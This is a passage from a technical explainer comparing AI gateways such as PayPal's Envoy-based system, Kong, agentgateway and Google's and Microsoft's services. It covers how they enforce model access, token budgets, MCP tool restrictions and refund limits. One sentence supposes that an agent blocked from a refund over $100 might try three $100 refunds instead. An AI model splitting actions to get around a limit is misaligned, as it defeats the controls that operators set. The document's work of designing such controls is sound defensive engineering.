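| Budget for the month | Spending that counts | Share used | Dana's next call |
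|---|---|---|---|
| $500 for A and B | $520 | 104% | Refused for A and B |
| $400 for A | $380 | 95% | Allowed, perhaps with a warning |
| $800 for A, B and C | $580 | 72.5% | Allowed |

PayPal's method makes budgets easy to change, but a strict new budget could lock out half a department within a minute of an administrator enabling it. Kong's token limit, by contrast, starts counting when the operator sets it up.

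A department can get approval for a higher limit on the same models and period, which then replaces the company's limit for its members. With a limit of $700, Dana would be at 74%. Rules can also apply to everyone who reports to a particular leader, directly or indirectly. If Dana's team moves to another leader, her limits change without anyone editing a rule.

An administrator can choose a pause instead of a block. A pause stops a person for a set number of hours, but only once per rule and period. Afterwards the person can keep spending, so a pause works as a strong reminder but doesn't cap the cost.

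The formula covers people, but PayPal governs applications through their registration and records their costs under the application's name. The shop's support agent would therefore need a separate limit for rule B.

### What happens when a part fails

PayPal's engineers asked of each component what should happen to a request if that component broke. Their answers differ by purpose:

| What goes wrong | What happens |
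|---|---|
| The control service is unavailable | The gateway refuses the request |
| A rule on model access produces an error | The gateway refuses the request |
| A budget rule produces an error | The gateway refuses the request if it is enforcing budgets, and otherwise logs the error |
| A check for private data can't finish | The gateway doesn't send the request to the provider |
| The registry or the rules are invalid at start-up | The gateway doesn't start |
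| A new set of rules fails to load | The previous set stays in force |
| The statistics service is unavailable | Requests continue as normal |

Access rules and checks for private data fail closed, meaning the gateway blocks requests when they are down, because otherwise an outage would remove the protection. Statistics fail open so that 12,000 developers can keep working when only the charts are missing.

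Keeping the previous rules when new ones fail to load avoids an outage, but if the security team has just banned a model, everyone can still use it. PayPal's management system therefore shows administrators both the version of the rules they saved and the version the gateway is enforcing.

The first row of the table also depends on how the control service stops. According to an older version of Envoy's *External processing service (proto)*, Envoy returns an error to the client if the connection to the service ends with an error, unless the operator has told it to ignore such errors. If the service closes the connection cleanly, Envoy continues without it. At PayPal an unchecked request would probably still fail, because the control service also supplies the provider's credential. A company whose service only approves or refuses requests lacks that protection, so it should test what happens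 when the service shuts down normally.

### Trying out rules without blocking anyone

PayPal's gateway always records spending, and a separate switch controls whether budgets block anyone. New budgets start in what the company calls shadow mode, where the gateway evaluates them on real traffic and shows people how much they have used, but doesn't block requests. Administrators can also test a draft rule against the current month's spending before they enable it, so they would know in advance if the $500 budget would have stopped 300 people last week.

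Budgets usually trigger an e-mail when 90% is used and a block at 100%. The gateway adds the current percentage to every response, so coding agents can show it as people work.

Department administrators can propose limits for their own staff. Unless the company allows automatic approval, a platform administrator has to approve each change, and nobody can approve their own. PayPal can tie an approval to the exact text the reviewer read, so the system detects any edit made between the review and the approval.

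PayPal introduced the gateway itself just as gradually. Hundreds of applications were already running, and the company ruled out any plan that required every team to change its code. Engineers first put Envoy in front of the old gateway without changing anything behind it. They then moved authentication, credentials, translation and budgets to the new system one at a time.

### Keeping private data from providers

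Prompts at a payments company can contain card numbers, names and dates of birth. For applications that handle such data, PayPal's gateway runs a data-loss prevention check before it sends the prompt to a provider. The check combines fixed patterns with a detection model that runs on PayPal's own machines. The model uses the surrounding text because whether a number is private may depend on its context.

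When the check finds private data, the gateway can do one of three things, depending on the application's settings:

- Block the request.
- Remove or mask the data.
- Replace each value with a realistic substitute and put the original back in the answer.

Masking can spoil the task, because a model can't apply an age limit to a date of birth it can't read. A substitute date lets the model answer, but the answer may be wrong if the substitute puts the customer on the other side of the limit. Substitution works better in conversations, where the model mostly needs to repeat a name or number in the right place.

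Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that the detector makes mistakes and that its accuracy varies with the type of data, but they give no error rates. The check therefore reduces exposure without eliminating it. In their design, each request carries an enforcement flag. If applications set this flag themselves, one that omits it might skip the check, so a company that copies the design would be safer having the gateway set it.

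Restoring the original values changes the answer, so for these applications the gateway has to process the response body as well. These applications lose some of the speed that PayPal gained by keeping decisions out of the stream.

### How much delay the gateway adds

PayPal measured the delay with a load generator and a simulated provider that always took 110 milliseconds. Each instance of the gateway had four virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, and each level of load ran for five minutes:

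| Instances | Requests per second | Median delay | 99th percentile | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,137 | 4 ms | 11 ms | 0 |
| 2 | 2,257 | 4 ms | 11 ms | 0 |
| 4 | 1,138 | 4 ms | 11 ms | 0 |
| 4 | 2,262 | 4 ms | 10 ms | 0 |

Doubling the load on two instances didn't change the delay, so requests were probably not queuing. PayPal didn't test higher loads, so the figures don't show at what load the gateway would start to slow down.

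The test was also easier than real use. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the control service could identify them from its memory. Timing stopped when the provider's answer began, so it left out the translation of streamed answers. Sasidharan and colleagues list the tested steps as authentication, model lookup, credential handling and request rewriting. That list omits budgets and data-loss prevention, and a detection model could easily take longer than everything else combined.

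Four milliseconds is therefore best treated as a minimum. Even a 20-millisecond delay would hardly matter for most uses, because a model usually takes a second or more to answer.

### What PayPal reports from production

As of September 2026, PayPal reports millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens a day, with 99.999% availability. By PayPal's own definition of availability, that would allow about five minutes of downtime a year. Google Cloud's customer story *PayPal* gives the same percentage for PayPal's most critical AI uses, but its source is Manoharan, one of the paper's authors, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

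PayPal also reports savings from prompt caching, in which a provider charges less for text it has recently processed. On one of its routes to Anthropic's models, the gateway marks the instructions and tool definitions that coding agents keep resending, so the provider caches them. The cache hit rate reached 96%, but only for the best workloads.

Voice support needed more work than text. A call can last 30 minutes, and restarting a proxy mid-call would cut the customer off. Before PayPal stops a proxy, it sends new calls elsewhere and waits up to an hour for the current ones to end. The company says it has updated the gateway more than ten times during live calls without dropping any of them.

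PayPal wrote about 52,000 lines of code for the gateway and its management systems, plus about 35,000 lines of tests, not counting Envoy. Nobody could verify a system of that size as completely as Anderson required, and it handles credentials for every provider. A small company would struggle to justify the effort, but it could copy the easier practices, such as trying out rules in shadow mode and deciding in advance how to handle each kind of failure.

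### Tools are still under separate control

PayPal's gateway controls which models a client may use, while a separate system, the Cosmos.AI MCP Hub, controls which tools that client may reach. Manoharan, quoted by Google Cloud, says there are hundreds of internal tools behind PayPal's MCP layer.

The model gateway records which tools each model calls, but PayPal uses this information to save money. If Dana's agent keeps sending the definition of a tool that the model hasn't called within a 24-hour window, the system can recommend removing it and estimate how many tokens that would save. Rules C and D would belong in the MCP Hub or in the tools themselves.

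Sasidharan and colleagues say they are still extending the gateway to MCP tool calls, with identity, policy and audit checks on every action. Rule E could benefit most, because one gateway would then handle both the e-mail and the refund, though it would still need a task number to link them. PayPal already has something similar to a task number. When an internal platform calls the gateway for an employee, it presents a signed token that can include workflow and run labels. PayPal uses these labels to attribute costs and doesn't let them grant permissions, but a rule could also use them to refuse a refund.

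## How do purpose-built AI proxies differ from a configured gateway?

A purpose-built AI proxy parses model or agent traffic and comes with code that finds the model's name, counts tokens and translates between formats. PayPal had to write that code for Envoy, which by itself treats a model call as an ordinary web request. Vendors sell purpose-built proxies as AI gateways, LLM gateways or agent gateways. The operator still has to write the rules, but those rules can refer directly to a model, a tool or a number of tokens.

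### Applications, network proxies and cloud services

LiteLLM, the proxy whose releases attackers faked in March, works at the application level. It is a Python program that runs like any other web service, so a team that writes Python can read and change it. *Benchmarking the LiteLLM Rust AI Gateway* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's developers have also launched an early beta written in Rust, a language that usually produces faster programs.

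Other products are network proxies, like NGINX and Envoy. Agent Router adds model and MCP functions to Envoy. It was called Envoy AI Gateway until it joined the Agentic AI Foundation, according to Tetrate (2026), a company that helps develop it. Much of its documentation still uses the old name. The proxy agentgateway doesn't run on Envoy. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Designing agentgateway* (2026) presents it as a single gateway for model calls, MCP, messages between agents and ordinary API traffic.

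Microsoft and Google offer gateways as cloud services, so customers don't have to run any software. Microsoft routes MCP traffic through its existing API gateway, API Management. Google's Agent Gateway has a rule language made for agents.

Kong's AI Gateway is a general-purpose gateway with AI functions added as plugins. The conditions in its rules can't read the request body, so each AI plugin has its own settings for what it parses. In agentgateway, by contrast, most kinds of policy can read the same set of parsed fields.

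At least one project has decided to stop supporting AI functions in a general proxy. CNCF's *kgateway v2.1 is released* (2025) announced that kgateway, a gateway for Kubernetes, would drop AI support from its Envoy-based proxies and directed users to agentgateway. This is weak evidence that Envoy is unsuited to AI traffic, because Solo.io started both kgateway and agentgateway, and Agent Router continues to build on Envoy.

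### The fields a rule can read

Agentgateway's rules use CEL, the language of Kong's conditions. These are some of the fields in agentgateway's *CEL reference* that matter for the shop:

| Field | Contents | Available |
|---|---|---|
| `llm.requestModel` | The model named in the request | Before the call |
| `llm.totalTokens` | Input and output tokens together | After the answer |
| `llm.toolCalls` | Tool calls that the model proposes | After the answer |
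| `mcp.methodName` | The MCP method, such as `tools/call` | Before the call |
| `mcp.tool.name` | The tool's name | Before the call |
| `mcp.tool.arguments` | The tool's arguments | Before the call, but not in MCP authorisation rules |
| `jwt.sub` | The caller's identity | Before the call |
| `request.agent.session` | A session ID from the client's headers | Before the call |

A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a signed access token. Once the gateway has checked the signature, rules can rely on the token's fields, called claims. The session ID is not protected by a signature.

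To save memory, agentgateway parses only the fields its rules refer to. A rule on the body fails to evaluate if the request is larger than agentgateway's buffer limit. Version 1.6 raised the default limit for model requests from 2 MiB to 32 MiB, so a long conversation is much less likely to exceed it.

An authorisation rule can't use the field `llm.toolCalls` to refuse a proposed call to `delete_customer`, because the rule runs before the model has answered. The shop could log the field and raise an alert, which would be the only warning if the tool runs on the agent's own machine.

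### Rule A in agentgateway

Suppose the support agent may use only `gpt-5.6`, while the shop's research team may use any OpenAI model. Following agentgateway's *HTTP authorization*, the shop could write this, with the block that validates JWTs left out:

```
llm:
  models:
  - name: "*"
    provider: openAI
    params:
      apiKey: "$OPENAI_API_KEY"
    authorization:
      rules:
      - allow: >-
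          jwt.sub == "support-agent" &&
          llm.requestModel == "gpt-5.6"
      - allow: 'jwt.team == "research"'
```

If a policy contains any allow rules, agentgateway refuses every request that doesn't match one. If it contains only deny and require rules, agentgateway permits every request that they don't block. Adding the first allow rule or deleting the last one therefore reverses the default for every caller.

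A proxy can also change the model name before it forwards a request. In one of agentgateway's examples, an entry called `gpt-4` requests `gpt-4o` from the provider. A rule that approves `gpt-4` then approves whatever model that entry requests. Agentgateway records the name the client sent in `llm.originalModel` and the model that answered in `llm.responseModel`. The shop should log `llm.responseModel` and compare it with its approved list.

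### Rules C and D in agentgateway

Rule C needs a separate policy, which agentgateway's *MCP authorization* describes:

```
mcp:
  port: 3000
  policies:
    mcpAuthorization:
      rules:
      - allow: >-
          jwt.sub == "support-agent" &&
          mcp.tool.name in ["lookup_order", "issue_refund"]
  targets:
  - name: shop
    mcp:
      host: http://shop-tools/mcp
```

This one rule meets both requirements of rule C. Agentgateway applies it to each entry in the tool list, so the agent never receives the definition of `delete_customer`, and again to each call. The NGINX map could refuse the call but could not remove the tool from the list.

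The same policy can't enforce rule D, because agentgateway doesn't set a tool's arguments there. The limit belongs in an authorisation policy on the route to the MCP server:

```
authorization:
  rules:
  - require: >-
      mcp.methodName in ["server/discover", "tools/list"] ||
      (mcp.methodName == "tools/call" &&
        (mcp.tool.name == "lookup_order" ||
          (mcp.tool.name == "issue_refund" &&
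           mcp.tool.arguments.amount > 0 &&
           mcp.tool.arguments.amount <= 100)))
```

If the amount is missing or is text, the comparison fails and the gateway refuses the call. The first line is necessary because a request for the tool list has no tool name, so the rule would otherwise fail on every such request and the agent would have no tools. A shop with older clients would have to add the methods they use, such as `initialize`.

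When agentgateway combines several MCP servers, it puts the server's name in front of each tool's name in the list. If the route-level field contained that longer name, the rule above would refuse refunds. A shorter rule that checks the amount only when the tool is `issue_refund`, and lets everything else through, would allow them without checking the amount.

The shop should use a test refund of $101 to check that rule D works on its installed version. The current documentation describes the development branch, which may be ahead of the latest release. As late as August, Jausovec (2026) wrote in *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway* that rules on arguments needed an external service.

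Agentgateway also has guardrails, which can read a tool's arguments and result. When a guardrail rejects a call, the agent receives a tool result containing the operator's message, according to agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails*. The operator could use this message to tell the model to pass large refunds to an employee, which might stop it from trying three $100 refunds instead.

Guardrails can also replace or mask parts of a result. The shop could therefore filter the delivery notes that `lookup_order` returns, which Kong's filters don't check in MCP traffic. Agentgateway applies its checks in this order:

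1. It validates the caller's token.
2. It leaves out any MCP server whose condition excludes this caller.
3. It runs the guardrails for requests.
4. It checks the called tool against the MCP authorisation rules.
5. It forwards the request.
6. It removes forbidden entries if the response is a tool list.
7. It runs the guardrails for responses.

Because authorisation comes after the request guardrails, a guardrail that rewrites a call can't give the agent a forbidden tool.

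If a rule is too complicated for CEL, a guardrail can call a custom service, which receives the method and parameters already parsed. Behind an ordinary HTTP gateway, the service would first have to reassemble the body and decode the MCP message, according to an earlier version of the same agentgateway page.

Agent Router can express rule D as well. According to Envoy AI Gateway's documentation, its CEL rules can use tool names and call arguments.

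### Counting tokens in streams

For rule B, the shop needs three lines inside a rate-limit policy, here in agentgateway's Kubernetes format:

```
traffic:
  rateLimit:
    local:
    - tokens: 200000
      unit: Hours
      key: jwt.sub
```

The `key` line gives each caller its own budget. Requests without a valid identity share one budget, so callers can't avoid the limit by leaving out the token. agentgateway's *Rate limiting for LLMs* explains that the gateway reserves an estimated amount from the budget for each call, as Kong does. For a streamed answer, it takes the count from the final chunk without holding back the text, so the shop doesn't need the script that NGINX would require.

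The limit is no more exact than Kong's, although agentgateway calls one of its budgets a "hard ceiling". Each copy of the gateway keeps its own count unless the operator adds an external rate-limit service. Agent Router always needs a database for its counts because Envoy AI Gateway requires Redis to store them.

A purpose-built proxy can reconcile differences in how providers count tokens. Some providers include tokens from the prompt cache in their input count, while others, such as Anthropic, leave them out. Agentgateway includes them in both cases, so a limit of 200,000 tokens means the same for either kind of provider. A token budget for Anthropic models may therefore run out sooner than Anthropic's own input counts suggest.

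Agentgateway can also limit spending in dollars. Its *Budget and spend limits* estimates the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 tokens at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. An even split of input and output tokens would cost $4.50, but 100,000 output tokens would cost $6.

### Translation still loses things

Purpose-built proxies convert much more than NGINX's demonstration did, but not everything. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, as of version 1.6 the proxy prefers to convert requests in Anthropic's format to the Responses API when the provider uses OpenAI's format. This conversion drops the record of the model's earlier extended thinking, which the previously preferred conversion to Chat Completions keeps.

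An agent might therefore reason less well after an upgrade, with no error in the log. The same release also improves the conversion, for example by carrying images in tool results. It also translates a provider's error about an overlong conversation so that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can shorten the conversation and try again. Using someone else's translator makes sense partly because few companies would find and fix such details themselves.

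### What Google's and Microsoft's services can check

Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* lists everything that a condition in Agent Gateway can read. For rule C, the shop could use this condition in a policy that grants access:

```
destination.agent_registry.mcp_server.name ==
  'projects/shop/locations/us-central1/mcpServers/shop-tools' &&
destination.agent_registry.mcp_server.tool.name in
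  ['lookup_order', 'issue_refund']
```

Google's conditions can also use an MCP server's annotations on its tools, while Kong ignores these annotations. A company with hundreds of tools could forbid all those marked as destructive without listing their names. This rule depends on the server's developers marking the tools correctly.

The list has no attribute for a tool's arguments, the number of tokens or the `model` field of a request, so these conditions cannot implement rules B, D or E. Rule A works only when the address determines the model. Some providers put the model's name in the path, where a condition can match it, but every Chat Completions request uses the same path.

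Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* distinguishes policies that use the request's headers from content-based policies, which inspect the payload. A content-based policy passes the decision to an extension, so the shop could write its own small service to enforce the refund limit.

Microsoft's version, which is in preview, is more limited so far. *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)* shows policies for rate limits, IP addresses, headers and routing, but none based on the tool's name. A larger problem is that the gateway handles only new MCP tools that are created in the Foundry portal, Microsoft's site for building agents, and that don't use managed OAuth, a sign-in method. Tools created before the company connected its gateway still call the MCP server directly. An administrator could write a correct policy without knowing that some tools bypass it,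 so Microsoft advises checking that each tool's address points to the gateway.

### The five rules in four products

The table shows whether each product can enforce a rule with configuration alone or needs custom code. Each cell names the documentation for the feature.

| Rule | NGINX with njs | Kong | agentgateway | Google Agent Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved model | Custom code: *Changes* | Built in: *AI Models* | Built in: *HTTP authorization* | Custom code: *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* |
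| B, 200,000 tokens an hour | Custom code: *Module ngx_http_js_module* | Built in, Enterprise licence: *AI Gateway Features June 2024* | Built in: *Rate limiting for LLMs* | Custom code, if the extension receives the answers: *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* |
| C, no `delete_customer` | Built in for calls: *Deploying NGINX as an API Gateway, Part 2*. Custom code for the tool list: *Module ngx_http_js_module* | Built in, Enterprise licence: *AI MCP Proxy* | Built in: *MCP authorization* | Built in: *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* |
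| D, at most $100 | Custom code: *Changes* | Custom code: *AI Policies* | Built in: *Variables and functions* | Custom code: *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* |
| E, no refund after an outside e-mail | Custom code and labels from the application: *Module ngx_http_js_module* | Custom code and labels from the application: *AI Policies* | Custom code and labels from the application: *About MCP guardrails* | Custom code and labels from the application: *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* |

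No cell is marked "not possible" because every product can pass a request to a program the operator writes. But the work required ranges from about ten lines of njs for rule A to a whole accounting system for rule B.

NGINX's built-in check for rule C and Kong's no-code enforcement of rule D both depend on MCP's new headers. Kong also needs the server to mark the amount to be copied into a header.

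In the table, Kong with an Enterprise licence differs from agentgateway only on rule D, which takes about 20 lines of Lua in Kong. A company that already pays for Kong would gain little on these five rules by switching to agentgateway.

For rule E, agentgateway recognises several session headers, including `x-session-id`, and makes the value available to its policies. The shop could use that value as the task number, but would still have to build everything else the rule needs.

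### Speed

Most of the published comparisons come from companies that sell or develop one of the products:

- Lin Sun of Solo.io tested agentgateway against LiteLLM with Fortio, a load generator, and a simulated model. At full load, agentgateway handled about ten times as many requests. Because this gave the two products different amounts of work, Sun (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentgateway vs LiteLLM Part 2*, repeated the comparison at 3,000 requests a second for both.
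- Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief technology officer, tested its Rust beta against its Python version and two rivals, Portkey and Bifrost. The beta added about a seventh of the delay that Bifrost did, and used about a ninth of the memory.
- Kong has published its own comparison with Portkey and LiteLLM.

Each developer chose the load, settings and competitors for its tests. The tests can show that a product handles a certain load, but they are poor evidence for ranking products.

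Tetrate's *Envoy AI Gateway Latency* reports that Broadcom measured Envoy AI Gateway under realistic business traffic and found that it added about 2 milliseconds of latency. Tetrate, which sells a product based on that gateway, puts the overhead at 0.01%. That percentage implies requests of about 20 seconds each, so the overhead looks small partly because the answers took so long.

The other, ComputeSDK's *AI Gateway Benchmarks*, sends real requests both through each gateway and directly to OpenAI to measure the delay the gateway adds. Its score gives 45% to the time for a complete answer on a new connection, 45% to the wait for the first token on an open one, and 10% to how fast the text arrives, then multiplies the total by the share of requests that succeed. In the run of 7 August 2026, a product called LLM Gateway came first of six with 90.8 points. LLM Gateway's *Ranked #1 on an Independent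 AI Gateway Benchmark* attributes this to consistent response times and says that its median was not the fastest, a difference that a single score hides.

None of these tests compares NGINX, Kong, agentgateway and Google's service under the same conditions, but for most companies this hardly matters. A gateway that adds 2 milliseconds to each model call would add 0.2 seconds to an agent's task of 100 calls. Capacity is rarely a problem either. Ten million requests a day average about 116 a second, far below the 3,000 in Sun's test, although peaks are higher.

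### NGINX in front of an AI gateway

A company can also use both kinds of gateway in a row. F5's *Expose with NGINX Ingress Controller* recommends this for F5's own AI Gateway. In the example, NGINX handles the parts of each request that it can check without parsing the prompt:

1. It accepts connections only from a trusted range of IP addresses.
2. It validates the caller's JWT, which requires the paid version, NGINX Plus.
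3. It rejects bodies larger than 512 KB and allows one request a second from each address.
4. It copies the token's audience claim into a header, `nic-aud`, and removes the token itself.
5. It forwards the request over a connection on which both sides present certificates.

The AI gateway then uses `nic-aud` to choose which set of AI rules to apply. A client that could connect to the AI gateway directly could write any value in that header and choose its own rules. The certificates prevent this, but the AI gateway accepts any certificate from the company's internal authority, so any other service that holds one could also connect. The company should use a separate authority for this connection.

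The example's limits need adjusting for agents. At four characters per token, 512 KB holds about 130,000 tokens, which a long task could exceed. One request a second may suit a single agent that waits for each answer, but not the support agent, which serves many customers at once from one address.

The audience claim names the service an access token is for, and two agents may hold access tokens for the same service. To give the support agent its own token budget, NGINX would also have to pass on that agent's identity.

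LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, uses a similar arrangement for its LangSmith platform. An Envoy-based proxy validates a JWT, gets the provider's key from a service written by the customer, and forwards the request to the provider or to another gateway, such as LiteLLM. LangChain warns that during an agent's run, the token's `sub` claim identifies the agent, and a separate claim identifies the person. A per-employee budget based on `sub` would therefore count each agent's usage instead of each employee's.

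Running two gateways means keeping two configurations consistent and updating two products. This setup makes most sense for a company that already runs NGINX for everything else, since it can keep its certificates, logs and identity checks where they are. Rules on tool calls belong in the second gateway because it is the last one that may rewrite the message.

### Keeping the old gateway or adding a new one

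The best argument for using an existing gateway is that the company already knows how to run it. The company has connected it to its identity system, set up alerts and decided who may change the rules, and the on-call engineers have probably repaired it before. If the rules concern only the caller, the approved model and a few tools, a configured NGINX or Kong is enough, and a new product would add another place where keys can leak.

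A purpose-built proxy saves the company from writing and maintaining code that parses each provider's format. This advantage grows with the number of providers and agents the company has.

Developers of these proxies also promise faster support for new protocols. Agentgateway publishes a new version every month, and Maniak (2026), in *Agentgateway v1.2.0*, argues that a gateway with yearly releases is already obsolete. Agentgateway's response to the July MCP revision partly supports this argument. By 20 August, about three weeks after the revision was finalized, Guan had reported that agentgateway supported both the old and the new protocol. Kong has also adapted to the revision, so the argument is stronger against a gateway whose operators write their own MCP scripts.

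Monthly releases also create regular work for operators. Before version 1.6, agentgateway recognised a model request by the end of its path, so `/tenant-a/v1/messages` worked like `/v1/messages`. Version 1.6 forwards the longer path without converting the format unless the operator configures the prefix. Some documentation is also out of date. *Budget and spend limits* still describes local token limits as gateway-wide, although version 1.6 allows a separate limit for each caller.

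For the shop, the choice depends mostly on the token budget (rule B) and on what it already runs. If it has Kong with an Enterprise licence, it should keep Kong and write the refund limit in Lua. If it has only NGINX, it can implement rules A, C and D as short scripts, but not a reliable token budget. It could then put a purpose-built proxy behind NGINX on the model route and leave the small refund check on the MCP route as it is.
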